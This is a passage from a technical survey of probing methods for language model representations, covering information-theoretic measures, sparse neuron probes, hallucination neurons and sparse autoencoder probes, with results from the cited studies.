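Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue instead, in *Conditional probing*, that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information does not account for the work of decrypting it.

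In Zhu and Rudzicz's equation, H(T) and I(T; R) are the same for every layer if every layer contains all the information in the text, so any difference in cross-entropy between layers comes from the probe's error. Pimentel and colleagues treat this as an error in the estimate, but it reflects how hard the property is to extract, which is what most other researchers want to know. Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by asking for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

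Their experiments support the same conclusion. In eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the best. On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages, by at most 9% of the label entropy. On dependency labels, such as subject or object, it beat fastText in all eleven, by at most 12%.

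In Turkish, BERT provided 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText did. In theory this is impossible, because a BERT activation identifies the word and therefore contains all the information in the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. So even with the best of 50 probes, they were partly measuring how easily a probe could learn from the available data.

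A control function, such as the step from BERT to fastText, removes information from the input, whereas a control task changes the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two kinds of control are equivalent and lead researchers to choose similar probes. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the selection criteria based on each control was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider this high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were similar. All of these correlations are weak, so the experiment is poor evidence that the choice of criterion doesn't matter.

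### A bound of zero with 66% accuracy

Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors, as *Bird's Eye* (2021) notes, and the lower bound can be very loose. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) calculated this bound for five versions of a model that answers questions about images. They trained linear probes to predict the answer letter from the activation that the model uses to produce its answer.

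The test had 191 questions, with correct answers A, B, C and D occurring 71, 70, 27 and 23 times. This gives a label entropy of 1.267 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Assuming equally frequent answers would have given 1.386 nats and raised every bound by 0.119. These are the results for three of the versions:

| Version | Probe accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Lower bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
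| Standard training | 69.1% | 1.151 | 0.116 |
| Alignment loss removed midway | 64.9% | 1.122 | 0.145 |
| Noise added in training | 66.0% | 1.307 | 0 |

The bound for the third version would be negative, so Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. The other two versions also had a bound of zero. But a probe that is right 66% of the time must be getting information from the activations, since always answering A would be right only 37% of the time.

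The cause is the probe's confidence. Cross-entropy is very high when a probe gives the correct answer a tiny probability, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. If the probe had picked the same answers but always given its top answer a probability of 0.66 and split the rest equally among the others, its cross-entropy would have been about 1.01 nats and the bound about 0.25, higher than any in the study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training with noise made the activations smoother. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because each probe had 2,048 weights per answer and only about 153 training questions. In either case, a low bound is not evidence that information is missing.

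### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count the effort of learning a property as part of the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

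Online coding includes this cost without sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same random starting weights, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent and continue until none are left.

The sum is the description length. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels, two classes and two representations, A and B:

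| Labels | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total, A | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 60 | 140 |
| Last 600 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 120 | 120 |
| All 1,000 | | | 330 | 450 |

Both representations give the same final loss, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference. A has the shorter description because a probe needs fewer examples to learn the property from it.

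Voita and Titov's second method, variational coding, directly measures how many bits it takes to describe the probe's weights. It encodes the weights relative to a prior, a distribution agreed in advance, and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. It also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. The probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. Those trained on real part-of-speech tags kept 33 to 75 neurons per layer, and those trained on Hewitt and Liang's random tags kept 137 to 481.

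Accuracy and description length differed most clearly on ELMo's layer 0, its word vectors before any context. An MLP probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, but the online description lengths were 173 and 302 kilobits. Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong answer here, though it is more that accuracy measures something different. The random tags are more predictable because a word's random tag never changes, while a word vector without context cannot show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. But a probe has to learn thousands of arbitrary pairings to predict the random tags, which makes their description length longer.

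Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Accuracy was higher on ELMo's first context layer than on its second with one seed, but the order was reversed with another. The description lengths of the two layers stayed well apart over five seeds. The two coding methods usually agreed, but they disagreed on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing). Variational coding gave the trained second layer a longer description than a layer with random weights, 56.8 kilobits compared with 54.3, while online coding gave the trained layer a shorter one, 55 kilobits compared with 65.

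Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that researchers can choose a prior that favours some probes. Online coding has no explicit prior, but the probe's design and training procedure similarly influence what it learns quickly.

### Usable information and conditional probing

Another approach is to state the restriction openly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces the ideal predictor with the best one in a chosen family V, such as all linear probes:

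H_V(T | R) = the lowest expected value of −log f(T | R) for any f in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the same minimum when the predictor has no input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, V-information can grow from one layer to the next. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a mathematics problem with one correct answer, where the problem already determines the answer but someone still has to work it out.

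V-information depends on the best probe in the family, not on how much data is needed to find that probe. If 0.2 bits were the lowest possible loss for both representations in the invented example, they would have the same V-information but different description lengths. Description length is useful to someone who plans to train a monitor on a few hundred examples, while V-information is more suitable for asking what a linear readout could extract with unlimited data.

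Hewitt and colleagues extended V-information to measure what an activation adds to a baseline. The usual method is to score one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, and subtract, but this can give a negative result even when the activations add useful information. For example, suppose an activation contained only the grammatical facts that a word's identity leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun in a given sentence. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on that activation would score below a probe on the baseline of a plain word vector.

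Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One takes the baseline B joined to the activation h, and the other takes B joined to a vector of zeros:

score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

The activation then only has to supply what B lacks. Pimentel and colleagues trained separate probes on BERT and fastText, so BERT could score below fastText in Turkish if its activations made words harder to identify. A conditional probe could ignore the BERT activation, so a negative result would only mean that training had failed to find the best probe.

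Hewitt and colleagues used the method to re-examine ELMo, whose two context layers had ranked differently by accuracy than by selectivity. The table combines part-of-speech results from three studies that used different data and probes, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
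| Selectivity of the same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online description length, in kilobits (Voita and Titov) | 96 | 115 | 1 |
| V-information minus that of layer 0, in bits (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Conditional V-information given layer 0, in bits (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |

Conditional probing partly supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation that words are easier to identify in layer 1. When both probes also receive the word vector, layer 1's lead falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Selectivity subtracts a probe's ability to identify words, whether or not the probe uses it, and so is higher for layer 2. Description length doesn't correct for word identity.

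The correction made more difference in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer. Simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors fades, while the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities and sentiment.

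### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues prefer to vary a probe's complexity and plot its accuracy at each level. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through these probes is the Pareto frontier. They summarise the frontier by the area under it, but advise against reporting that number alone. The frontiers of two representations can cross, in which case one representation is better for simple probes and the other for complex ones.

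They argue that accuracy and simplicity are each useless as a goal without the other. Choosing only for accuracy turns probing into the ordinary task of building a good tagger. Choosing only for simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 at the position assigned to the word and zeros elsewhere. A very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, and no representation makes the word's identity easier to find than a one-hot vector does. Random vectors, one per word, also beat BERT in most cases when simplicity is the only goal.

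The result also depends on how one defines complexity. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), and added the nuclear norm to the training loss as a penalty. For probes of any type, they shuffled the labels and measured accuracy on the training examples. High accuracy shows that the probe can memorise, which shuffled-label controls on new examples cannot show.

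By these measures, fastText seemed to encode more about parts of speech and dependency labels than BERT did. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which depend mostly on word identity. Accounting for a probe's complexity cannot make up for a task that hardly needs context. When the researchers trained probes to predict complete dependency trees instead, BERT and similar models did far better than fastText.

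### A mathematical case for simple probes

All these measures leave the choice of probe family to the researcher. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive it from the principle that whether a property counts as accessible should not depend on which of two equivalent models a researcher probes. Suppose two models give identical scores to every possible next token on every input, and each computes those scores from its last activation with a linear readout. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, an invertible affine map, h′ = Ah + b, relates the two sets of activations. A family that contains a probe for one model should therefore contain its counterpart for the other.

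They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which is how they define a shallow probe. The only families that meet both requirements are the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, which can express a relation such as "these two features are equal". In a synthetic test of that relation, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a quadratic probe 100%. The activations contained the full answer, but a linear probe could use almost none of it.

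The theorem gives linear probes a better justification than habit, but it doesn't settle how complex a probe should be. It allows polynomial probes of any degree, and the number of coefficients grows quickly with degree. With 1,000 dimensions, a single output needs 1,001 coefficients at degree 1 and 501,501 at degree 2. Symmetry alone doesn't exclude neural networks, because the first layer of a fixed-width MLP can absorb an affine change, so the result is still an MLP of the same width. The second requirement, that the probes form a linear space, does exclude them, but Lee and Kondor relax it when they use low-rank quadratic probes. Their proof also covers only the last layer, while researchers often probe middle layers, where Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other symmetries may apply.

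Their main language experiment shows why extra complexity still needs scrutiny. They tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using scores from 30 linear probes on each of the two words. On three Pythia models, a linear combination of these scores had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, a full quadratic 0.82 to 0.87 and a low-rank quadratic 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic overfitted, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training data. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model never processed them together. It represented each word's number, and the quadratic probe made the comparison. The better score is useful for building a detector, but it isn't evidence that the model represents agreement.

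The symmetry argument also counts against limiting a probe's capacity through sparsity, since a probe with few non-zero weights in one coordinate system usually has many in another. The argument is weaker for MLP neurons because their coordinates are not arbitrary.

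## What does a probe gain from being limited to a few neurons?

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 3, for example, it might compute w₁₂a₁₂ + w₄₀₇a₄₀₇ + w₁₉₉₃a₁₉₉₃ + b, where a₁₂ is the activation of neuron 12. It ignores every other neuron in the layer. If the probe scores well, researchers can study those three neurons on other texts or switch them off. With only three weights, the probe also has little capacity to memorise words.

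Choosing the neurons is also a form of fitting. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons in each layer, so there are about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five neurons. Specifying one takes only about 63 bits, far less than specifying 16,384 weights. But if there are few examples, some set may match the labels by chance, so a shuffled-label control for a sparse probe has to repeat the neuron selection as well as the training.

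### How to choose the neurons

Trying every set of neurons is impractical, and finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Adding the best neuron one at a time is faster, but it requires a new probe for each candidate at every step. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* gives the example of choosing 50 of the 768 coordinates in a BERT activation, which takes more than 37,000 probes.

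Many methods score each neuron separately and keep the top k. The simplest score is the difference of class means, which is the gap between a neuron's average activation on positive examples and its average on negative ones. Another score is the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the label. It can pick out a neuron that has the same average activation in both classes but varies more in one, although a linear probe can make little use of such a neuron.

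Scoring neurons separately can miss useful combinations. Suppose neuron A carries the property plus some noise, and neuron B carries only the same noise. B alone can't predict the property and has the same average in both classes, but A − B predicts the property perfectly. Methods that train a probe on many neurons at once can find such pairs. One such method, L1 regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to Σ|w_i| to the training loss, which drives most weights to exactly zero, and researchers keep the neurons with the k largest weights. Another, adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed, trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them and repeats with a smaller k each time.

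Gurnee and colleagues also proposed optimal sparse probing, which uses a cutting-plane algorithm and can prove that no better set of neurons exists. The lowest possible training loss for any one set is easy to compute, and the calculation also gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. A solver picks the set with the lowest bound, computes its actual loss, adds the new bound to its list and repeats. It stops when the best loss so far is no higher than the lowest bound for any set.

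To compare the methods, Gurnee and colleagues trained a new logistic regression probe on each method's chosen neurons. The table shows average F1 scores on new examples, using the best layer for each combination of model and feature:

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
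| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The difference of class means is never more than two points behind the best method, and it is about 180 times faster than optimal sparse probing. L1 weights beat optimal sparse probing at k = 8, but Gurnee and colleagues had restricted the optimal method's search to save time. It searched only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and was stopped after a minute, a limit it often reached, while the L1 probe could choose from 1,024 neurons. Neuron B in the example above would not have been among those 50.

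### Why the method suits MLP neurons

A sparse probe is informative only if individual coordinates mean something. This is more likely for MLP neurons than for the residual stream because the nonlinear function σ acts on the neurons. For this reason, researchers say that MLP neurons form a privileged basis.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons are just an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They multiplied the neuron activations by random matrices, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of neurons, and trained one-coordinate probes to detect compound words in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. The best 50 neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 mixtures did, so the choice is not arbitrary.

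*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that MLP neurons give descriptions of a model's computations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

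### What sparse probes found in the Pythia models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models for over 100 yes/no features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", researchers looked in early layers for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word in other phrases. Many single neurons separated the two cases almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at the texts that most strongly activate a neuron would have hidden this variety.

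The model can still identify the phrase by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise respond mostly to different phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word pairs in the data. This is superposition, and it works well for two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and large negative biases, which help suppress interference in a simple mathematical model of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence, since other causes could produce the same pattern.

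In middle layers, they found neurons that seem dedicated to one kind of context, such as French text, code in the Go programming language or US patent documents. They checked the French neurons in several steps:

1. They trained one-neuron probes on activations averaged over whole passages of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, to find a neuron that separates French from the rest.
2. They recorded the neuron's activation on every token. This ruled out a neuron that responds only to French nouns, for example, which could also have a high average on French passages.
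3. They compared the same token in different contexts, to see whether the neuron helps to tell apart words that several languages share. A neuron for Go code gave a clear example: it was active on "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.
4. They set the neuron to zero and measured the model's loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, switching off one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Other languages were nearly unaffected.

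The last step is evidence that the models use these neurons. The effect is much smaller in the large model, where other neurons may also carry the information. If so, "the French neuron" would be a less accurate description there. Even in the small model, the evidence does not prove that the neuron responds only to French. The neuron is also active on French names in other languages, and it could respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

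Gurnee and colleagues also varied k from 256 down to 1 to see how model size affects sparsity. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same score, particularly for programming languages and facts about people. The number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple text features needed fewer neurons in the smallest models, possibly because larger models split a general neuron into several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model.

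Some properties were spread across many neurons. The probe for false factual statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy on the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this probe detected surprising continuations rather than falsehood.

### Reading precision and recall

Precision and recall can show how a neuron's concept differs from the label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens are verbs, and a neuron is active on 60 tokens, 54 of them verbs. Its precision is 54/60 = 0.90, and its recall is 54/100 = 0.54. Nearly all the tokens it is active on are verbs, but it is inactive on almost half of the verbs, which suggests that it responds to a narrower category. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron like this in the largest model. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs.

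High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron's category is broader than the label. One neuron found with a probe for passive verbs was also active on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles. But a neuron that responds to several unrelated things would have the same pattern of scores, so researchers have to look at the false positives to tell the two cases apart.

If a probe scores low with one neuron but high with several, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be split across neurons for more specific features. For example, "is an athlete" may be spread over separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. Researchers can check for this kind of split, because only one of those neurons should be active for each athlete. The check doesn't work for a feature such as "living female footballer", which combines three properties that are all present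 at once.

### What the negative examples decide

The choice of negative examples also determines which neuron a probe selects. For example, the negatives for a politician probe should include both text about other people and political text that names no politician. Otherwise, the probe may select a neuron that responds to people or politics in general.

Gurnee and colleagues used this approach for compound words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 passages ending with it, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending with a different first word followed by its second word. This prevented the probe for "social security" from succeeding with a neuron for "social" or "security" alone. For verb tense, they used only other verbs as negative examples, so that a general verb neuron would not help.

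A neuron can look more specific than it is if the test set contains too few negatives, even well-chosen ones. In the verb example, the neuron was active on 6 of the 900 negative tokens, or 0.67%. If the label applied to only 1% of a million tokens, a neuron with the same error rates would be active on 5,400 positives and 6,600 negatives, and its precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.45. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score.

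Averaging activations over a passage hides how a neuron's activation varies from token to token. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every French token has the same average as a neuron with an activation of 5 on one token in five, such as every noun, and 0 on the rest. A probe trained on averages cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to all French text from one that responds only to French nouns, which is why Gurnee and colleagues had to examine individual tokens.

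### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Earlier researchers had tried to locate grammatical information in particular coordinates. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, called this intrinsic probing because the aim is to learn how a representation encodes a property, as well as whether a probe can predict it. They called the coordinates of BERT's word vectors "neurons", though the case for a privileged basis is weaker there than for MLP neurons.

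To reduce the computation that greedy selection requires, they used a probe that needs training only once. For each label, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution described by a mean vector and a covariance matrix. They could then get a probe for a smaller set of coordinates by deleting the entries for the others. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 coordinates were enough on average to capture much of the information that the probe could extract. In English, two coordinates were enough to largely separate past from present tense.

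The Gaussian probe fails when the activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The latent-variable version avoids that assumption by training one probe on many random subsets of coordinates, so that the same weights work reasonably well for any subset. In a comparison on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute, it generally gave higher lower bounds on mutual information than the Gaussian probe or an ordinary linear probe with the unused coordinates set to zero.

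Both methods judge a set of coordinates by how well a probe can use it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. To separate the two, they paired a linear and a Gaussian classifier with seven rankings of the coordinates in multilingual BERT. Six of the rankings came from a linear probe, the Gaussian probe and the difference of class means, each in normal and reversed order, and the seventh was random.

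Antverg and Belinkov ran this comparison on 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In almost half of them, the normal rankings did better than the random one, which did better than the reversed ones, as expected. In the others, one classifier with a random or even reversed ranking could outperform the other classifier with its own preferred ranking. The classifier that did so was often the Gaussian one, but it was also less selective, so they attribute part of its success to memorising words. A researcher who saw only its high accuracy could wrongly attribute that accuracy to the choice of neurons.

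Using the same classifier for every ranking changes the comparison. The linear classifier did better on small sets when the Gaussian method chose the coordinates, but on larger sets it did better with the ranking from its own weights. So a ranking that is good for choosing 10 coordinates may not be good for choosing 200.

The coordinates that best predicted an attribute were not always the ones that most affected the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov took the top coordinates from three rankings, shifted them from one label's average towards another's, and counted how often the model's output kept the same word but changed its form. For singular and plural in Spanish at the last layer, this happened in 40% of predictions with the difference-of-means ranking, 23% with the linear ranking and 16% with the Gaussian. Yet the difference-of-means ranking was usually the worst of the three by probe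 accuracy.

Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as a way to avoid confusing rankings with classifiers. They trained the same type of classifier on every set of neurons, so a difference in score reflects the selection, and a proof of optimality would rule out a bad search as the cause of a low score. But a proof covers at most the 50 shortlisted neurons, for one training set and one strength of regularisation, and the one-minute limit often prevented a proof altogether. Most importantly, the best set may not be the only good one, and Gurnee and colleagues note that sparse probes can miss important neurons that duplicate the ones they select.

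### Hallucination neurons in newer models

Recent work on hallucinations shows why duplicates matter. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained L1-regularised probes to predict whether an answer to a trivia question was false, using measures of how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. Across six models from the Mistral, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the probes kept less than 0.1% of the neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, the probe kept about 35 out of 348,160.

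A probe on the selected neurons of Gemma-3-4B was 76.9% accurate on trivia questions, compared with 62.0% for a probe on equally many random neurons. On biomedical questions, which were not in the training data, the accuracies were 71.0% and 56.0%. Probes on selected neurons were more accurate than probes on random ones in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the probe on selected neurons was 43.1% accurate and the probe on random neurons was 50.6% accurate.

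These results are good evidence that a few neurons can help detect hallucinations. They are weaker evidence that these particular neurons are special, because a selected set would outperform a random one even if thousands of neurons carried the same signal. A better test would remove the selected neurons and check how well a probe does with the next-best set.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested in other ways whether the selection is unique. They repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it with stricter labels, keeping only questions where all ten generated answers were right or all ten were wrong. In Gemma, the probe selected 9 neurons for trivia (AUC 0.811), 8 for biomedical questions (0.974) and 4 for questions from web searches (0.628). Detection worked well on two of the three datasets with fewer neurons than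 Gao and colleagues used.

The choice of neurons was much less reliable. Cavus and colleagues checked 22 selected neurons. For trivia, they used a second run that had selected 10. Of the 22, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. If two neurons always have the same activation, L1 regularisation penalises weights of 2 and 0 as much as weights of 1 and 1, so chance variation in the data can decide which neuron the probe selects. L2 regularisation penalises Σw_i² instead, which favours sharing the weight equally.

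The results matched this explanation. Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection. The average overlap between two of the resulting sets of neurons, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. For two sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six. Only 10%, 25% and 0% of the selected neurons, respectively, were also among the top neurons under L2 when equally many were taken.

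A probe can also transfer between datasets even when different neurons are selected for each. The neurons selected for the biomedical and web datasets did not overlap, but the web probe had an AUC of 0.809 on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are representatives of a larger group that carries information about hallucinations. They recommend checking correlations, stability and overlap before claiming to have located a behaviour, though they acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb.

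They also report that switching off the selected neurons had a significant effect. For trivia, it lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, and the significance test compared the model without the selected neurons only with the unaltered model. The result is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons matter more than others.

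Researchers can also look for important neurons without training a probe. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranks neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the model's prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking recovered many of the neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic through interventions: 17 of 28 for addition, 20 of 26 for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Sparse probes only find neurons that correlate with a label, so neurons that this method also identifies are better candidates for further study than those that a probe alone selects.

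## Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes than raw activations?

In a comparison on 113 datasets, probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations. An SAE learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which limits what a probe on a few neurons can detect. Researchers hoped that each SAE direction would stand for one concept, so that a probe on these features might need fewer examples than a probe on the raw activation.

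### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation h, they compute

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the value of one latent, which is a unit of the learned set. The function σ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

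‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty for using many latents, such as the sum of their values, and λ sets its strength. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in this way, and other researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models. Google DeepMind's open collection, Gemma Scope, includes SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents for Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. Nobody specifies in advance what a latent should mean, so researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate the latent most strongly and ask it for a description.

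There are good reasons to expect latents to help when data are scarce or noisy. With 20 training examples, a probe on 3,584 coordinates can separate the classes in many ways, most of which will fail on new examples. If a latent already matches the concept, training only has to select that latent. A probe with few weights is also less able to fit wrong labels or accidental differences between the classes.

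SAE latents cannot contain more information about a label than the raw activation does, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect. An SAE probe can therefore outperform a probe on raw activations only if the latents make the label so much easier to learn that the gain outweighs this loss.

When examples are few, choosing among so many latents also risks picking one that matches the labels only by chance. Suppose each of 131,072 latents were active on a random half of all inputs. With ten training examples, each latent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about 128 latents would look like perfect detectors. Real latents are inactive on most inputs, which makes such coincidences rarer.

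### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built their SAE probes in four steps:

1. Run the language model on each prompt and store the activation at the last token.
2. Pass this activation through the SAE's encoder to get the latents.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest difference of class means on the training examples, a score that had also worked well for choosing neurons.
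4. Train a logistic regression on these k latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights.

They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for better performance.

Each dataset poses a yes/no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and Kantamneni and colleagues replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the SAE probes with five methods that use the raw activation:

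- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels an example according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- an MLP

If researchers train probes on many SAEs and report the one with the best test score, luck alone can make SAEs look better than the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation examples and recorded only that method's AUC on the test examples. They did this once with the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the baselines.

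With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on the validation examples by luck.

This result was not surprising, since a dense probe has little need of help when data are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four harder regimes:

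| Regime | What they varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes available |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes available |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels corrupted | One SAE probe and logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text or altered names | One SAE probe and logistic regression |

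They did not use the quiver rule for wrong labels or changed inputs, because the validation examples would have been a poor guide to the test examples. In the first three regimes in the table, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, even though the quiver rule picked them for up to 40 datasets. On changed inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

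Two choices in the set-up could have affected the comparison in opposite directions. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. If a concept needs only a few latents at another layer but many at layer 20, this choice hurts a 16-latent probe more than a dense one. They also chose which SAEs to include based on average test scores in a preliminary run, which favours the SAE probes.

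### The latent that missed French living rooms

One of the tests with changed inputs shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the changed test set contained French translations. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on the English sentences but only 0.64 on the French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues then used GPT-4o to translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent activated most on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

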